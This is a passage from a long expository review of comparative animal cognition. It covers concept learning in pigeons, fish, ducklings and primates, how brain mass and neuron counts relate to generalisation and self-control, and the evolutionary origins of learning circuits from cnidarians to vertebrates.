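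Rats at first seemed far worse than monkeys. After 78 problems with objects, they were right only about 75 per cent of the time. That figure averages their second to tenth attempts at each problem, which should have been easier than the second attempt alone. Other researchers suspected that the rats' eyesight was the cause, so they used smells instead of objects. Rats then improved much faster and came close to the monkeys.

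Each species in the same/different experiments also learned faster with practice, needing fewer trials for each larger set of pictures than for the first eight. Goodman repeatedly swapped the correct responses for four experienced pigeons. After the first swap, they had to peck the rectangle when the pictures were the same and the lower picture when the pictures differed, and the next swap restored the original responses. After 12 reversals, the birds applied the current rule to new pictures as accurately as to familiar ones. Pigeons can evidently learn a relation without tying it permanently to one response.

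### Guppies and ducklings

Gjinaj and colleagues gave guppies a matching task in which the sample stayed in view. Three groups of ten guppies each completed one version of the task, with 240 trials over 20 days. The fish chose correctly 57 per cent of the time with two colours, 58 per cent with two shapes and 62 per cent with 12 shapes. All three scores are better than chance, but only 20 of the 30 fish beat chance individually. Another 25 fish dropped out before the end.

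These results are little help in judging the effect of set size. The difference between two colours and 12 shapes was statistically significant, but colours may just be harder for guppies to match than shapes. Comparing 2 shapes with 12 is fairer, and that difference was not significant. Gjinaj and colleagues do not claim that the fish learned a concept of sameness, because they never tested the fish with new items. Without that concept, a guppy could still have learned to choose the circle after a circle and the triangle after a triangle.

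Other fish have given mixed results. Gjinaj and colleagues cite a study in which goldfish reached 75 per cent correct with coloured lights, but only after 70 sessions of 120 trials each. Malawi cichlids and archerfish failed to learn to match shapes in 400 trials. *Same/Different Abstract Concept Learning by Archerfish (Toxotes chatareus)* reports that only one of five fish reached the required standard within 20 sessions on a same/different task with six stimuli.

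The best evidence for a general rule comes from cleaner wrasse, which saw each of 400 shapes only once and performed above chance within 200 trials. Gjinaj and colleagues point out that these fish had no separate transfer test either, but every trial tested them on new shapes, so memorising shapes could not have helped. The fish may still have relied on a simple visual resemblance between the sample and its match.

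Ducklings seem to need almost no examples. In a 2016 experiment described by Wright and Kelly, Martinho and Kacelnik used imprinting, in which a newly hatched duckling learns to follow a moving thing, normally its mother. Each duckling spent 25 minutes with a pair of objects moving around an arena. Some ducklings saw two identical objects, and others saw two different ones. After half an hour in the dark, the duckling could follow either of two new pairs, one identical and one mismatched. The ducklings preferred the pair with the same relation as the one they had imprinted on.

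So one pair was apparently enough for the ducklings, while adult pigeons, crows and monkeys needed thousands of trials, but the tasks differ. A duckling only has to follow something, while a pigeon also has to learn what the white rectangle is for, which may have taken many of its 3,000 to 4,000 trials. The duckling also learns only one relation, and it could succeed by preferring more or less varied pairs. Wright and Kelly suggest giving grown ducks the same task as the pigeons to see whether early imprinting helps them. Imprinting might make no difference, or it might bias a duck towards the answer that matches the relation it imprinted on.

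### Macphail's hypothesis

Macphail would have expected many of these results, since he attributed the apparent gaps between non-human species to contextual variables such as eyesight and motivation. The 1985 version of his hypothesis held that non-human vertebrates do not differ in either the kind or the degree of their intellect. M. E. Bitterman had suggested in 1965 that such variables might explain why fish did not improve at a task in which the correct answer kept switching. The rats that caught up when they could use smell show that a gap can disappear when the task suits the animal.

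Bitterman and Macphail both saw that nobody can list every factor that might affect an animal's performance, so a defender of the hypothesis can answer any failure by suggesting another factor. Some of the suggested factors, such as eyesight and hunger, are separate from intellect, but the number of examples an animal needs to grasp a rule is close to what most people would mean by learning ability. If pigeons need three pictures and 20 pecks where monkeys need only two pictures and one touch, adjusting the conditions for the pigeons shows that they can learn the rule, but not that they learn it as easily as monkeys do.

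Colombo and Scarf take roughly this position. They find no differences of kind among the apes, monkeys, rats and birds they review, but they think species differ in how much an experimenter has to adjust the conditions before an animal shows what it can do. This keeps Macphail's claim that vertebrates other than humans don't differ in kind of intelligence, but gives up his claim that they don't differ in degree.

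Experimenters can respond to the hypothesis by deliberately varying the suspected factor. If hunger might explain a failure, for example, they can repeat the task at several levels of hunger. If the animals fail at every level, hunger is probably not the reason. The set-size experiments varied the number of pictures in the same way. They cannot rule out every other factor, but they overturned the belief that pigeons lack the ability altogether, which rested largely on experiments with few pictures.

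Researchers still disagree about what the successful animals have learned. *Learning same and different relations* (2021) argues that a sense of similarity is common across species but that abstract representations of same and different are not. It also argues that symbols help both humans and chimpanzees form these representations. On this view, a pigeon that reaches 82 per cent with new pictures may be judging how alike two pictures look. Harder tests, such as judging relations between relations, could help settle this.

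### Comparing mistakes

Another reply is to compare the mistakes animals make. Scarf and Colombo (2020), in *Columban Simulation Project 2.0*, use an example from the 1980s to explain why comparing their successes is not enough. Robert Epstein and colleagues trained pigeons to push a small box towards a target and to climb on a box to peck a toy banana. When the researchers put the box in one corner and hung the banana in another, a pigeon pushed the box under the banana, climbed up and pecked it, much as a chimpanzee had in Wolfgang Köhler's famous experiment. Macphail saw every reason to think the two animals had solved the problem in the same way. Scarf and Colombo object that similar behaviour can have different causes, especially after so much training.

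They therefore looked at errors as well as scores. In one comparison, two monkeys had learned to put displays of one to four items in order, and four pigeons had learned to do so with one to three. Both species then had to order pairs of numbers from five to nine, which they had not trained with. The monkeys were right 74 per cent of the time and the pigeons 73.6 per cent. Both did better when the numbers were further apart, and also when their ratio was further from one, so that 1 and 2 were easier to tell apart than 8 and 9.

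In the other comparison, baboons and pigeons learned to distinguish four-letter English words from non-words such as DMET. They could learn which combinations of letters were common without being able to read. On words they had never seen, the baboons scored 62.1 per cent and the pigeons 63 per cent. Both species did better with words that contained common pairs of letters and, like people, tended to mistake DNOE for a word after learning DONE.

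The match between the species is impressive, but similarity between the stimuli could produce most of these errors. DNOE shares all its letters with DONE, and any animal that perceives quantities imprecisely will confuse 8 with 9 more often than 1 with 2. The results are good evidence that pigeons and primates both generalise by similarity in these tasks. They are weaker evidence that the two have the same concept of number, or that they process letters in the same way beyond relying on similarity.

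The species differed in how long they took to learn. The monkeys learned their number lists within months, while the pigeons needed well over a year to learn shorter ones. The baboons learned between 81 and 308 words each in a month and a half, while the pigeons took two years or more to learn between 26 and 58. Scarf and Colombo have seen similar gaps in many tasks and doubt that any change in procedure would remove them. Macphail himself admitted in 1987 that he could not claim strong support for the view that species do not differ in degree.

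## Does brain size or neuron number predict how well an animal generalises?

Monkeys, which have much larger brains than pigeons, learned to order numbers within months, while pigeons needed more than a year. To test whether brain size explains such gaps, researchers would ideally compare brain size with transfer to new items in dozens of species. The same/different experiments with growing sets of pictures covered only five species, and two of those were monkeys and two were members of the crow family, so they provide little more than three independent cases. Most of the evidence comes from tests of other abilities, especially self-control.

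### Four ways to measure a brain

Brain mass is the easiest measure. Among non-human primates it is also the best predictor of cognitive ability, according to a 2007 analysis by Deaner and colleagues cited in *The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009). It predicts ability less well across wider groups of animals. Cows and horses have brains four to five times as large as a macaque's, but Herculano-Houzel considers macaques far more flexible in their behaviour.

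A second measure compares the brain with the body, since a large body may need a large brain just to run it. Harry Jerison's *encephalisation quotient* divides an animal's brain mass by the brain mass of a typical mammal of the same size:

$$EQ = \frac{B}{0.12\,M^{0.67}}$$

Here $B$ is brain mass and $M$ is body mass, both in grams. A 70-kilogram person with a 1.5-kilogram brain scores about 7.1, higher than any other mammal. If the same person gains 30 kilograms, the score falls to about 5.6, although the brain has not changed.

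The quotient also ranks some animals wrongly. Capuchin monkeys score much higher than gorillas, but gorillas do better on cognitive tests. The result depends on the comparison group too. The human brain is about seven times heavier than expected for a mammal, but in Herculano-Houzel's sample of primates its mass differed from the expected value by only 10 per cent. She suspects that gorillas and orangutans have unusually large bodies, rather than humans having unusually large brains for their size.

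The other two measures are the total number of neurons and the number in the pallium, the upper part of the forebrain. The two counts can differ widely. Nearly all of the African elephant's 257 billion neurons are in the cerebellum, and the rest of its brain has about 6.4 billion, while the human cortex alone has about 16 billion. Birds lack a layered cortex like ours but have a pallium, so researchers can compare them with mammals by counting pallial neurons. This measure can't be used for bees because insects have no pallium.

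### Turning a brain into soup

Textbooks used to state that the human brain has 100 billion neurons. In 2007 Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent asked senior neuroscientists where the figure came from, and none could name an original source. One older method estimated such numbers by measuring neuron density in a few areas and multiplying by the volume of the whole structure. The estimate is wrong if those areas are not typical.

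Herculano-Houzel and Lent had introduced another method in 2005, the *isotropic fractionator*, which removes the problem by destroying the structure. *Larger Fish Have Larger Brains With More Neurons* describes the steps. Researchers cut the preserved brain into regions and grind each one in a detergent that dissolves the cells' outer membranes but leaves the nuclei whole. They add a dye that makes DNA glow, mix the liquid until the nuclei are evenly spread, and count the nuclei in a few tiny samples under a microscope. A second stain attaches to NeuN, a protein in the nuclei of most neurons but not of other cells, and shows what share of the nuclei came from neurons.

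Suppose a region produces 40 millilitres of liquid, and a sample of 100 nanolitres (a ten-thousandth of a millilitre) contains 150 nuclei. The region therefore had 150 × 10,000 × 40 = 60 million cells. If 40 per cent of the nuclei take up the second stain, 24 million of the cells were neurons.

The calculation assumes that every cell has exactly one nucleus and that no nuclei were lost. Repeated samples agree fairly well. In *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla*, a study of hoofed mammals, the standard deviation between samples was usually no more than 10 per cent of their average, and never more than 15 per cent. However, samples can agree closely even if the second stain always misses some neurons. The method also destroys all evidence of how the neurons were connected.

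### Why a capuchin has more neurons than a capybara

These counts showed that two brains of the same mass can differ greatly in neuron number. Herculano-Houzel found that brain mass $M$ increases with the number of neurons $N$ according to a different rule in each group:

$$M_{\text{rodent}} \propto N^{1.55} \qquad M_{\text{primate}} \propto N^{1.06}$$

If one rodent species has ten times as many neurons as another, its brain is about $10^{1.55} \approx 35$ times heavier. The same increase makes a primate brain only about 11 times heavier, because rodent species with more neurons also have larger neurons on average, while average neuron size stays about the same across primate species.

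The capybara, a giant rodent, has a 75-gram brain with 1.6 billion neurons. A capuchin monkey's brain weighs 52 grams but has 3.7 billion neurons, and its cortex has about four times as many as the capybara's. Herculano-Houzel argues that this explains why capuchins are cleverer. The counts are reliable, but she offers little evidence about the capybara's abilities beyond a general description of how the two animals behave, and she cites no study that gave both the same test.

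Herculano-Houzel compares the human brain with that of an imaginary rodent with the same number of neurons. A rodent brain of human size, 1.5 kilograms, should have about 12 billion neurons. Reaching the human count of 86 billion would take about 7.2 times as many, which multiplies the mass by $7.2^{1.55} \approx 21$ and gives about 32 kilograms. Her own figure is 35 kilograms, and the difference comes from rounding. The largest known brains, those of whales, weigh about 9 kilograms. She concludes that humans could have so many neurons because their ancestors were already primates.

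### Is the human brain only an enlarged primate brain?

Herculano-Houzel used the two rules to predict how many neurons a 1.5-kilogram brain should contain, then compared the predictions with the human count. The data behind the primate rule did not include humans.

| Neurons in a brain of about 1.5 kg | Rodent rule | Primate rule | Human count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole brain | 12 billion | 93 billion | 86 billion |
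| Cerebral cortex | 2 billion | 25 billion | 16 billion |
| Cerebellum | 10 billion | 61 to 70 billion | 69 billion |

The human total is within 8 per cent of the primate prediction and about seven times the rodent prediction. This is good evidence that humans follow something close to the primate rule. The fit is poorer for the cortex, which has 36 per cent fewer neurons than predicted, partly because it weighs 1,233 grams instead of the predicted 1,412. This shortfall has little effect on the whole-brain total because four in five human neurons are in the cerebellum.

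In a later review, *The Remarkable, Yet Not Extraordinary, Human Brain*, Herculano-Houzel (2013) suggests that human cognitive abilities might result simply from the total number of neurons. Since the elephant count came out the following year, anyone who still holds this view has to specify which neurons matter. Extra neurons also need more energy. Rodent and primate brains use about 6 kilocalories a day for every billion neurons, so the human brain needs about 516 kilocalories a day. She thinks cooking may have made this possible by letting human ancestors get more energy from food in less time.

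Even among primate brains that follow the rule, some proportions change with size. In larger primate cortices, a smaller share of neurons send fibres into the white matter, which connects distant areas. The number that do grows roughly as $N^{0.84}$, where $N$ is the total number of cortical neurons, so a cortex with ten times as many neurons has only about seven times as many long-distance ones. Larger primate brains rely more on local connections, so "scaled-up" describes their neuron numbers better than their wiring.

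Researchers also dispute whether one part of the human brain grew more than the rest. The usual candidate is the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, which helps with planning and self-control. Gabi and colleagues (2016) found no relative increase in its number of neurons in primate or human evolution, and Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region* (2016) summarises the work as evidence that the total matters. Other researchers have reported differences that such a count could miss. Herculano-Houzel cites work by Semendeferi and colleagues suggesting that one prefrontal region, area 10, has relatively more neurons in humans, and work by Schoenemann and colleagues on the volume of prefrontal white matter.

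Researchers have also looked for types of neuron found only in humans. Von Economo neurons, which are large and spindle-shaped, were once a candidate, but later studies also found them in elephants and whales. Herculano-Houzel accepts that particular arrangements of neurons may contribute to human thought, along with the large number of neurons. Given her counts, we needn't suppose that human brains are an exception to the primate rule for brain size, but the counts can't show that human circuits work like a monkey's.

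### Small brains packed with neurons

Birds show even more clearly that brain mass is a poor guide to neuron number. Olkowicz, Kocourek and colleagues (2016) examined the brains of 28 bird species in *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain*. Parrots and songbirds (which include crows) had on average twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass.

Parrots and songbirds also have a larger share of their neurons in the pallium than mammals do. Using the same data, *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* calculated that parrots have 1.6 pallial neurons for every neuron in the cerebellum, while songbirds have 0.98 and mammals 0.26. *Bird brains* suggests that flight favoured light brains with small, tightly packed neurons, and that signals may travel faster between such neurons.

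Neuron numbers also vary among birds. According to *Apes, feathered apes and pigeons* (2017), magpies have 6 times as many pallial neurons as pigeons, rooks 11 times and ravens 17 times. Even budgerigars have twice as many. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* describes a survey by Sol and colleagues, which found that bird species with more pallial neurons innovate more. But the survey found the same association with brain mass, both absolute and relative to body size, so it does little to show which measure best predicts innovation. Innovation is also an imprecise measure of generalisation, because a bird may discover a new food through boldness or luck.

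### Self-control in 36 species

*The Evolution of Self-Control* (MacLean, Hare and colleagues, 2014), the largest behavioural comparison, tested 567 animals from 36 species of mammals and birds on two tasks. It used brain volume because neuron counts existed for too few species.

In the cylinder task, an animal first learned to take food from an opaque tube by reaching in at one end. The experimenters then replaced the tube with a transparent one. The animal succeeded if it still went round to the end instead of reaching straight for the visible food and hitting the wall. The "A not B" task used three containers in a row. The animal found food in a container at one end three times, then watched the experimenter put food there again and move it to the container at the other end. Each animal had one chance to search the right container.

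Species with larger brains did better on the cylinder task and on a combined score for the 23 species that took both tests. Brain volume explained between 43 and 60 per cent of the variation in these scores. Brain volume relative to body mass explained only 3 per cent of the variation in the combined score, while Jerison's quotient explained 33 per cent. The analysis accounted for shared ancestry, since closely related species may score alike because they inherited the same traits.

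Across all the species, a model using only body mass fitted the scores almost as well as one using brain volume. The difference was 0.77 on a statistical scale where researchers usually want at least 2 before preferring one model. Among primates the difference was 3.12, so the study gives much reason to credit the brain rather than body size only in that group.

Primate species that eat more kinds of food also had more self-control. Dietary variety and brain volume together explained 80 per cent of the variation among primates, with dietary variety explaining more than brain volume. A varied diet may favour animals that can give up an old habit, or it may provide the energy for a larger brain. The size of a species' social groups did not predict its self-control.

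*Self-control has a social role in primates*, a 2025 reanalysis, questioned how far the result extends. Monkeys and apes were the only animals in it that beat chance on the "A not B" task, where chance was one in three, or one in two if the animals ignored the middle container. However, the reanalysis included only three bird species on that task, too few to show that birds lack the ability. MacLean and colleagues also found a link with brain size among the non-primates, on the cylinder task and the combined score but not on "A not B", although the reanalysis cites them as having found one only in monkeys and apes.

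Self-control is also only a proxy for generalisation. In the cylinder task, an animal has to apply a known action, reaching round the end, to a tube that looks new. But it could understand that the new tube works like the old one and still fail because it cannot stop itself from grabbing. In "A not B", the animal has to abandon a habit when the food moves, which does not require it to recognise anything new. A pigeon could also have enough self-control to pass both tasks and still memorise every display in a same/different experiment.

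Researchers disagree about whether the tasks measure self-control. *The comparative science of "self-control"* praises the size of the data set but argues that it gives no insight into how self-control evolved. *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* distinguishes holding back a useless movement, which the cylinder task tests, from turning down a small reward now for a larger one later, which parrots do well. The paper's title suggests that their difficulty with the cylinder may come from the task.

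### Breeding guppies for larger brains

Species differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the brain. Selective breeding comes closer, because it lets researchers change brain size within one species. *Brain size affects the behavioural response to predators in female guppies* describes how Alexander Kotrschal, Niclas Kolm and colleagues did this. They began with three groups of 75 pairs of guppies. After each pair had bred, they weighed the parents' brains and compared the weights with those expected for fish of that body size. They bred the next generation from the offspring of the quarter with the largest brains relative to body size and, separately, from the offspring of the quarter with the smallest, then repeated the process.

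The two kinds of guppy differed in relative brain size by about 9 per cent in females after two generations, and by 15.4 per cent by the fifth. They also differed in neuron number, by 11.9 per cent. Neuron number had to be checked because, within a species, a larger brain does not always have more neurons. Herculano-Houzel mentions preliminary data from rats of the same age in which brain size and neuron number were unrelated.

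Some of the results favoured the larger brains. Females with larger brains did better in a task involving number, and Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014) found in *A larger brain confers a benefit* that males with larger brains learned a route through a maze to a female faster. Susan Healy and Candy Rowe disputed the conclusion that larger brains had improved learning in the number task, and Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) defended it in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*.

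The later experiment in *Brain size does not predict learning strategies in a serial reversal* (Boussard, Buechel and colleagues, 2020) bears most directly on generalisation. The researchers trained 96 females, half from each kind of line, to find food under a red or a yellow disc, and switched the rewarded colour ten times, after 30 trials each time. A fish that learned how the problem worked would need fewer trials after each successive switch, much as Harlow's monkeys improved from one pair of objects to the next.

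Brain size made no difference to how well the fish learned the first colour. Within each reversal, the larger-brained fish improved somewhat faster. But neither group learned from one reversal to the next, and both made more errors as the reversals went on. By the last day of the final reversal, the smaller-brained fish chose correctly 63 per cent of the time and the larger-brained fish 68 per cent, compared with well over 90 per cent for both on the last day with the first colour.

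Boussard and colleagues also credit the larger-brained fish with better memory. These fish made more mistakes on the first trial after a switch, apparently because they remembered the old colour better over the two-day break. However, every switch came after such a break, so a fish that had worked out the pattern could have used the break as a cue to change colours.

The failure to find a difference is weak evidence that brain size has no effect on generalising a rule. If neither group can do a task, the task cannot show which would be better at it. The difference in brains was also small, at 11.9 per cent. That is about a sixth of a doubling, whereas the difference between pigeons and magpies is more than two and a half doublings. The experiment suggests that extra neurons can speed up ordinary learning before they visibly improve the learning of a general strategy.

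### More of the same circuits

In *Are Bigger Brains Better?* (2009), Lars Chittka and Jeremy Niven argued that larger brains often contain more copies of the same circuits. The copies let an animal perceive more detail and store more memories, but don't necessarily give it a new kind of thinking.

The insect smell circuit shows how neuron number could affect generalisation. Suppose each smell activates a random 6 per cent of the mushroom body's Kenyon cells. In a brain with 100 Kenyon cells, each smell activates six. About a third of the time, two unrelated smells will share at least one of their six cells, and a response to one smell will then spread to the other. In a brain with 10,000 Kenyon cells, each smell activates 600, and two unrelated smells will nearly always share between 25 and 47 of them. The average overlap is still 6 per cent, but accidental overlaps as large as one in six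 practically disappear.

The larger brain therefore generalises in the same way but makes fewer mistakes. It can also learn more smells before the memories interfere with one another. These differences of degree come purely from copying Kenyon cells. But copying them would not, on its own, let a brain that lacked a signal for "same" produce one.

Adding connections can even make learning worse, if each connection is a little unreliable. Suppose the connections that control a response all adjust after each mistake. More of them can move the response towards the right answer faster, but each new one partly repeats the work of the others, so the benefit grows more slowly than their number. Each connection also drifts at random, and these errors add up. A simple formula for the net improvement per trial with $n$ connections is

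$$I(n) = a\sqrt{n} - cn$$

where $a$ is the strength of the learning signal and $c$ is the damage done by the noise in each connection. With invented values of $a = 2$ and $c = 0.1$, the improvement is 7.5 with 25 connections and 10 with 100. With 400 connections it is zero, because the noise cancels everything the circuit learns. The best number is $(a/2c)^2$, here 100.

The limit depends on the noise. If the connections become twice as reliable, so that $c$ is 0.05, the best number rises to 400. A harder task may also need more connections to represent the answer. So the argument does not set a maximum size for brains, but it implies that a brain cannot keep improving at a fixed task just by adding connections, unless it also controls their noise or uses them for something else.

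### Elephants, whales, crows and bees

Asian elephants had the lowest score of any species on "A not B", the only one of the self-control experiment's two tasks they took. If brain mass or total neuron number predicted performance, they should have excelled. In Nautilus' *The Paradox of the Elephant Brain*, the explanation that most interests Herculano-Houzel is that elephants have too few neurons in the prefrontal cortex.

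This keeps the idea that neuron number matters, but limits it to one brain region. Before anyone had counted, she predicted that an African elephant would have about 3 billion neurons in its cortex. That is nearly three times as many as a capuchin has, and capuchins did about as well as apes on the self-control tasks, so the total number of neurons in the cortex can't explain why the elephants failed. MacLean and colleagues advise great caution with the elephant result, since it comes from a single task that each animal attempted once.

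Whales have the largest brains, but predictions of their neuron numbers vary too widely to test whether neuron number predicts how well an animal generalises. For the 3.65-kilogram brain of a false killer whale, the rodent rule gives 3 billion neurons in the cortex and the primate rule gives 55 billion. Herculano-Houzel expected whales and elephants to fit the rodent rule better, because neurons in their cortex are sparse. Such predictions can be badly wrong. The rodent rule gave 21 billion neurons for the elephant's cerebellum, but the count found about 250 billion.

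Crows provide the best support for using the number of pallial neurons as a predictor. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* reports that these birds matched great apes on the cylinder task despite having much smaller brains. Their densely packed neurons can be only part of the explanation. Parrots have similar numbers of pallial neurons but did poorly on the same task, and *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* reports a high score for a small songbird whose brain is far smaller than a raven's.

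Magpies have six times as many pallial neurons as pigeons, but pigeons needed only twice as many pictures for full transfer in the same/different task, and even that difference depended on how many pictures the pigeons started with. Ravens would make a useful test because they have almost three times as many pallial neurons as magpies. If these neurons determine how many examples a bird needs, ravens should reach full transfer with fewer pictures than magpies when both start with the same set.

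Bees' ability to generalise is the hardest to explain by any measure of brain size. They have under a million neurons, yet they transferred a matching rule from colours to striped patterns. An animal therefore does not need hundreds of millions of neurons to apply a simple relation to new things. The result does not show that bees generalise better than pigeons, because the pigeons' matching tasks were arranged differently.

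## Is the shared design inherited, or did it evolve several times?

Honeybees and pigeons can both learn to match colours, and they share an ancestor that lived before insects or birds existed. That ancestor may already have had the learning circuits that bees and pigeons seem to share, or it may have had something much simpler, from which each lineage evolved its own circuits.

The answer can differ for different parts of the design. One part is the molecules that strengthen or weaken synapses (the connections between neurons), together with the rules for when they do so. Another is circuit patterns, such as the mushroom body's, in which many selective cells connect to a few output neurons. A third is the layout of the whole brain. Two brains can share molecules and circuit patterns but have different layouts. Waddell and Park predict that comparing insects with humans will reveal "conserved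 cellular and molecular operations". This prediction is mostly about the molecules and their rules, so it could be right even if no structure in an insect's brain corresponds to any structure in ours.

### Learning without a central brain

Jellyfish and sea anemones are cnidarians, the sister group of the bilaterians, which include worms, insects and vertebrates. Cnidarians have neurons but no central brain. If they learn by the same means as bilaterians, the molecules and rules of learning are probably older than brains. In 2021 there was little evidence that cnidarians could learn by association. *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?* cites a single positive report, of a sea anemone that learned to contract its tentacles in response to a light that predicted a shock, and adds that later work had not replicated it.

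Botton-Amiot, Martinez and Sprecher (2023), in *Associative learning in the cnidarian Nematostella vectensis*, tried again with the starlet sea anemone, which has no eyes but can sense light. Over 50 minutes, they gave the animals 20 pulses of light and 20 weak electric shocks, which make an anemone pull in its tentacles. The light and shock came together for one group and at different times for the other. When they switched on the light alone ten minutes later, 72 per cent of the first group retracted, compared with 30 per cent of the second. Both groups had received the same number of lights and shocks, so the difference must come from the timing. An automated analysis of other animals counted only those that shortened by more than 10 per cent, and found a smaller gap, of 49 to 24 per cent.

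In the same year, Jan Bielecki and colleagues reported that Caribbean box jellyfish, which steer between mangrove roots in the wild, can learn to avoid obstacles after bumping into them. According to *Associative learning* (2023), a commentary on the study, no earlier study had convincingly shown a cnidarian learning from the results of its own actions.

These jellyfish have no brain, but Science News Explores' *These jellyfish can learn without brains* describes four structures called rhopalia that hang from the animal's body, each with six eyes and about 1,000 neurons. The learning seems to happen in the rhopalia. In Smithsonian Magazine's *Brainless jellyfish are capable of learning, study suggests*, Gaëlle Botton-Amiot, who worked on the anemones but not on the jellyfish, asks how the four rhopalia coordinate. Nobody knows whether a jellyfish that lost one would still remember what it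 had learned.

Bielecki suggests in Science News' *These brainless jellyfish use their eyes and bundles of nerves to learn* that learning may be "an integral part of nerve cells". If so, the common ancestor of cnidarians and bilaterians could probably learn too, since biologists generally agree that both groups inherited their nervous systems from a shared nerve net. Botton-Amiot and colleagues accept that this is possible, but also that cnidarians may have evolved learning separately.

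The molecules involved in learning could settle whether the design was inherited. Biologists have worked out much of the chemistry of learning in small bilaterians. *Fear conditioning in invertebrates* covers the fruit fly, the nematode and a sea slug with about 20,000 neurons. In one important sequence, a messenger molecule called cyclic AMP activates an enzyme called protein kinase A. The enzyme then activates a protein called CREB, which switches on genes that help make a memory last. An animal could in principle learn with different molecules, so finding this sequence in anemones would be good evidence of inheritance. Whether anemones use it is an open question, according to Botton-Amiot and colleagues.

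Dopamine determines which connections change in a fly's mushroom body, but it may have taken on that job after learning first evolved. Biologists still debate whether cnidarians use it. Botton-Amiot and colleagues cite a 2022 preprint whose title calls neuromodulation by monoamines, the family that includes dopamine and octopamine, "a Bilaterian innovation". Bees and pigeons could still have inherited monoamines from their common ancestor, which was a bilaterian. The details have changed since then. Octopamine can replace a sugar reward in bees, while the equivalent signal in vertebrates is mainly dopamine.

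### Choosing actions, from lampreys to mammals

Within the vertebrates, there is good evidence that one whole circuit, the *basal ganglia*, is old. This group of structures deep in the forebrain helps an animal choose between competing actions. Its output neurons normally hold movements back. Cells in the striatum, the main input region, release an action by inhibiting those output neurons. A longer route through the basal ganglia has the opposite effect, which helps suppress unwanted actions. Dopamine adjusts the balance between the two routes.

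Lampreys, jawless fish shaped like eels, have the same arrangement. According to *The Dopamine D2 Receptor Gene in Lamprey, Its Expression in the Striatum*, researchers have identified all the components of the basal ganglia in lampreys, whose lineage split from the main vertebrate line about 560 million years ago. The neurons also contain the same chemicals, with substance P in the short route and enkephalin in the long one. A circuit could choose actions just as well with other chemicals, so this match is hard to explain unless lampreys and mammals inherited it. However, two parts of the circuit are intermingled in lampreys and birds but separate in mammals.

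Some reviewers are more cautious about when the basal ganglia evolved. *Separation of Channels Subserving Approach and Avoidance/Escape* places them in all jawed vertebrates and "possibly in all vertebrates", which leaves it uncertain whether lampreys, which are jawless, have them. Even if the basal ganglia arose only with jawed vertebrates, they are older than the cerebral cortex. *The Dopaminergic Control of Movement* concludes that the dopamine neurons that act on the basal ganglia also arose early in vertebrate history and have changed little.

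The vertebrate nervous system is the closest anatomical example of an old design that grew. *The neural bases of vertebrate motor behaviour through the lens of evolution* compares lampreys with mammals and finds their nervous systems organised in a remarkably similar way, although mammals have far more neurons in practically every structure and a much wider range of movements. But the review also credits the primate neocortex, the layered outer part of the mammalian brain, with adding fine control of movement, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of extra neurons from that of new structures.

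### Do insects have basal ganglia?

The nearest insect equivalent is the *central complex*, a set of connected structures in the middle of the brain. One of them, the protocerebral bridge, is a row of modules, with nine on each side in the fruit fly and as few as five in some other insects. *Evolutionarily conserved mechanisms for the selection and maintenance of behavioural activity* describes how these modules represent where things are around the animal. The central complex also helps an insect start, stop, turn and orient itself by the sky.

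In 2013 Nicholas Strausfeld and Frank Hirth argued that the central complex and the basal ganglia have a common origin. Part of their case is that similar genes build both. *The Tiny Drosophila Melanogaster for the Biggest Answers in Huntington's Disease* names six genes or pairs of genes, including *Pax6* and *Dlx1/2*, that help build the striatum in vertebrates and have counterparts in the fly. In 2020 Bridi, Ludlow and colleagues, including Strausfeld and Hirth, extended the genetic argument to the midbrain in *Ancestral regulatory mechanisms specify conserved midbrain circuitry in arthropods and vertebrates*.

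The strength of the evidence from six shared genes depends on whether the genes are independent of one another. Suppose a given gene has an 80 per cent chance of being active in both structures if they have a common origin, and a 25 per cent chance if they do not. Finding one gene active in both multiplies the odds of a common origin by 0.8/0.25 = 3.2. Finding six independent genes would multiply them by $3.2^6$, or more than a thousand. But developmental genes switch one another on. If one gene controls the other five, all six will nearly always be active together, and finding them multiplies the odds by little more than 3.2. The true value is somewhere between these two figures, and nobody has a good way to calculate it.

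The genes could also show that two structures grow in corresponding parts of the embryo without showing that the adult circuits are the same. The common ancestor of insects and vertebrates might have had a patch of tissue there with a few neurons for steering, from which each group later evolved its own circuit. Biologists call this *deep homology*, meaning that the structures evolved separately but from the same inherited genetic instructions.

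Comparisons based on function are even less decisive. The World Economic Forum's *Can insects teach us about the origins of consciousness?* also proposes a vertebrate counterpart to the central complex, but a different one, the midbrain, because both combine perception, memory and bodily needs to select actions. The essay claims only that they do the same job. Both comparisons could fairly describe what the central complex does, but they cannot both identify its closest relative by descent.

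Vision is a simpler example of the problem. In flies and mice, signals from the eye split into one pathway for light getting brighter and another for light getting dimmer. Later cells detect motion, and their output feeds into signals for four main directions. *Putting the "Biology" Back into "Neurobiology"* presents this under the heading of deep homology, but also calls it a robust solution to the problem of detecting motion. If the solution is that good, the two lineages could have evolved it separately, and the similarity would be poor evidence of shared inheritance.

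The central complex is certainly old within the arthropods, because insects, spiders and crustaceans all have one, according to *Olfactory navigation in arthropods*. That it shares an evolutionary origin with the basal ganglia is a serious hypothesis, but much less evidence supports it than supports a shared origin for the basal ganglia of lampreys and mammals.

### Mushroom bodies and the pallium

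A similar argument connects the insect mushroom body with the vertebrate pallium. Some annelids (segmented worms) also have mushroom bodies, and Detlev Arendt and colleagues compared gene activity in the brain of one marine species, *Platynereis dumerilii*, with that in vertebrates. *Evolution of bilaterian central nervous systems* summarises the findings. A gene called *FoxG1* is active in the vertebrate pallium and at the tip of the worm's brain. Another, *Wnt5/8*, is active in the pallium and in the worm's mushroom bodies, in both cases on either side of a region where a third gene is active. On this account, the common ancestor of worms, insects and vertebrates already had a centre for linking smells with other things, and mushroom bodies and the pallium both descend from it.

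Later work on the worm has made the idea more plausible in one respect. *Whole-head recording of chemosensory activity in the marine annelid Platynereis dumerilii* reports that cells in its mushroom bodies respond to chemicals in the water, but later than the main sense organs, as expected of cells that combine signals from elsewhere. The study didn't test whether the worm's mushroom bodies store memories, as those of insects do.

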